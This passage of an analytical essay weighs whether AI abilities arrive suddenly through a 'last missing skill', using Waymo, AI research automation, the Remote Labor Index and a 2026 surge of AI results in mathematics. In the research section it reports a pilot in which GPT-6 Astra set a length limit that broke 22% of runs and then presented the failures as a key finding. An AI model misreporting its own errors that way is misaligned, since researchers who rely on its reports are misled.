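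Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that new physics was a good reason to expect something unusual from the atomic bomb, but asks what the equivalent reason is for AI. Without one, he would start from how often technology in general does something unusual, which he puts at about 5% for illustration. Bensinger points to humans, whose brains can do particle physics even though they evolved when there was no science to do.

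Bensinger is right that knowledge of a mechanism should override a base rate. Physicists had identified the mechanism for the atomic bomb, but nobody has done so for AI. One candidate is AI that improves AI, where each improvement might lead to more than one further improvement. AI Impacts considers this possibility and notes that feedback loops are common but very rarely come to dominate.

### Driverless cars

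Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, lets us test the uneven-skills argument on its own example. It opened a service without safety drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, and in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. It began taking public riders on freeways in late 2025. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

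The same article reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This part of the argument is therefore well supported, since a system that replaces drivers can be much safer than they are, at least on the roads where Waymo chose to operate.

Road safety as a whole has not jumped, however, because Waymo's cars improve it only as fast as they spread, and after six years they still do a tiny share of the driving. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's 270 million miles are less than 0.01% of one year's driving. If its cars took over a tenth of all driving and kept the same advantage, injury crashes would fall by about 8%.

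A weak component can halt a deployed service, as happened with Waymo's driverless freeway rides. Several Waymo cars entered a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

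A weakness in handling closures therefore held back freeway driving, much as we would expect from the last-component claim, but city service continued. A company can open a service where its product works, which is like keeping the largest component of a graph and ignoring the isolated vertices. People can also fill some of the gaps. Waymo's remote staff, for example, advise a car when it meets a situation it can't resolve.

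Another difference is that the random graph process never removes an edge, whereas Waymo gained freeway driving, lost it, regained it and lost it again. Some of these changes depended on a regulator's decision, so their dates are not a direct record of what the cars could do.

### Research work

AI research combines many kinds of work, such as choosing questions, writing code and judging results. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

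That is a very fast rise, but we can't tell from two figures six months apart whether it was steady or came in one jump. Even a steady rise could consist of sudden changes in individual tasks, as in the skill-quantum model. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, modelled on the US government's database of occupations, divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one. If there were sixty equally large tasks and each passed suddenly from people to AI, each change would add only 1.7 percentage points, and going from 1% to 26% would take 15 of them.

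Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, have also tested models on their own jobs, using the standards they apply to human colleagues. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

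The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average, about 82%, but none of the six reached the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. These look like several weaknesses, although poor judgement of quality might cause all of them.

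The models also rated their own output above better human work. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's estimate, which relied on ratings by its own models.

Hong and colleagues expect people to hand tasks over to AI as it becomes good enough at each one. This had already happened with a basic chart-making task, which Epoch partly automated and removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart at the first attempt. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore partly reflects the test's design, since tasks that models can do may no longer be in it.

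The Remote Labor Index shows a similar pattern in freelance work. It measures how often AI completes a whole project, such as an architectural design or an animation, to a standard a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a success rate of 2.5% for the best system when the index began, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The index has 240 projects, so these rates correspond to 6, 20 and about 38 completed projects.

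Each project is all-or-nothing, and each may have had its own last missing skill. But if nearly all of them had lacked only the same skill, most should have become possible together. Instead, the best system still could not complete about 200 projects.

### Will the unevenness last?

Researchers often call AI's mixture of strengths and weaknesses "jagged", a term from a study co-authored by Ethan Mollick. This unevenness can appear even within technical subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but scored 164 on its index for software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1.

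Some people expect AI's weaknesses to disappear, resulting in "drop-in remote workers" that can do everything a remote employee does. An employer could then use AI without reorganising any work. This applies the last-component claim to whole jobs, since an AI becomes a drop-in replacement only when it has every skill the job needs.

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, gave the talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* in October 2025. She doubts that AI will transform the economy only once it has all the skills of a human worker. AI may transform it in other ways before then, as organisations adapt to use the skills that arrive early and people do the rest of the work.

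Toner's argument is based on the reasons some abilities lag. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but a business strategy can't be checked quickly. Some jobs also depend on information that is hard to put into text. A colleague of Toner's who manages grants has to know which official guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Other jobs require physical work, or expose AI to people trying to trick it. Progress on one of these problems may do little for the others, so it is hard to tell which component would come last.

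People often reply that AI will fix its remaining weaknesses once it can automate AI research, and Toner accepts that this could be right. In that case, AI might gain the missing skills in quick succession, though people might still notice the change gradually if AI had already taken over most of the work.

The weaknesses have certainly changed since Toner's talk, which described models that couldn't count how many times two lines crossed. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. Mollick considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, meaning it nearly matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, but still finds it well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

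If AGI has to match people at every task, its arrival depends on the last missing skill. Under a definition that requires only "most" tasks, it can arrive while some skills are still missing, and people will disagree about the date.

### Mathematics

Mathematics is the strongest case for an abrupt change. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. This was more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

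By AI Impacts' standard, the surge in mathematics was more than 30 years of progress in half a year, on a measure that mathematicians had cared about for decades. In discussing the game-playing system AlphaZero, AI Impacts wrote that it would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI progress included even one large jump on a measure that people had worked to improve. The surge nearly meets that condition. It came from several models over several months rather than from a single advance, but it still weakens the argument that such jumps are too rare to expect.

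The abilities behind the surge had been growing before it began. Litt (2026) recalls in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems could not reliably add two numbers three years earlier, and that two laboratories' models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 AI was solving problems written for top experts. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that in June 2026 four AI systems between them passed seven of ten research problems in a test run by mathematicians.

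So Christiano was right to expect useful predecessors, though some came only months before the surge. Partial progress on a famous problem also doesn't count as solving it, so the number solved can rise suddenly even when ability improves steadily.

Lists of solved problems can also be years out of date. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 entries on Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier.

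AI also became useful in mathematics without having every skill of a mathematician. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), the blogger dynomight estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though it can often do hours of work in minutes. The other parts of the job include thinking of theorems, writing up results and reorganising them to make them clearer, and AI is still bad at some of these. If AI did a third of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, productivity would rise by 50%.

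### Looking for the missing skill in mathematics

None of these accounts traces the surge to a last missing skill. They do let us check some candidates.

The analysis by djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This counts against the possibility that AI became good at finding counterexamples, which can settle a famous conjecture without a long proof.

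Another candidate is the ability to coordinate thousands of AI agents on one problem. OpenAI had done this before, but mostly did not for its largest release of results, in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, 63% of which it described as fully solved. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, too little for a large team of agents. At least one result, a major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from this standard procedure.

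The ability to write proofs that a computer can check doesn't seem to be the last missing skill either, since only 42% of the results came with a complete proof of this kind.

The surge may have required only better reliability at each step, not a new skill. Under the product model, a 500-step proof succeeds in 0.7% of attempts if each step is 99% reliable, and in 61% if each is 99.9% reliable. A real AI model can do better by going back to correct its mistakes.

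We can sometimes say exactly what a proof was missing. One of the October papers is about whether any algorithm can tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new theorems from the same release, so it wasn't complete until the model had proved both. But we can't infer from this which skill, if any, earlier models lacked.

To find that out, we would have to change one component and keep everything else the same, as Baherwani and colleagues did when they patched attention patterns. The history of AI doesn't offer such controlled comparisons. A new model may have more training, different data and better tools at once, and whichever of these changed last can look like the missing component in hindsight. Publication dates are also misleading. OpenAI released all 372 results on a single day, which would look sudden even if the model's abilities had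 grown slowly for months.

Outsiders can't reconstruct much of what happened, because OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. The company could learn more by giving the same 4,000 problems to a series of older models, with the same tools and computing time. If the number solved rose steadily across the models, a single missing skill probably wouldn't explain the results. If it jumped between two models, researchers could look for what had changed and try adding it to the older one.
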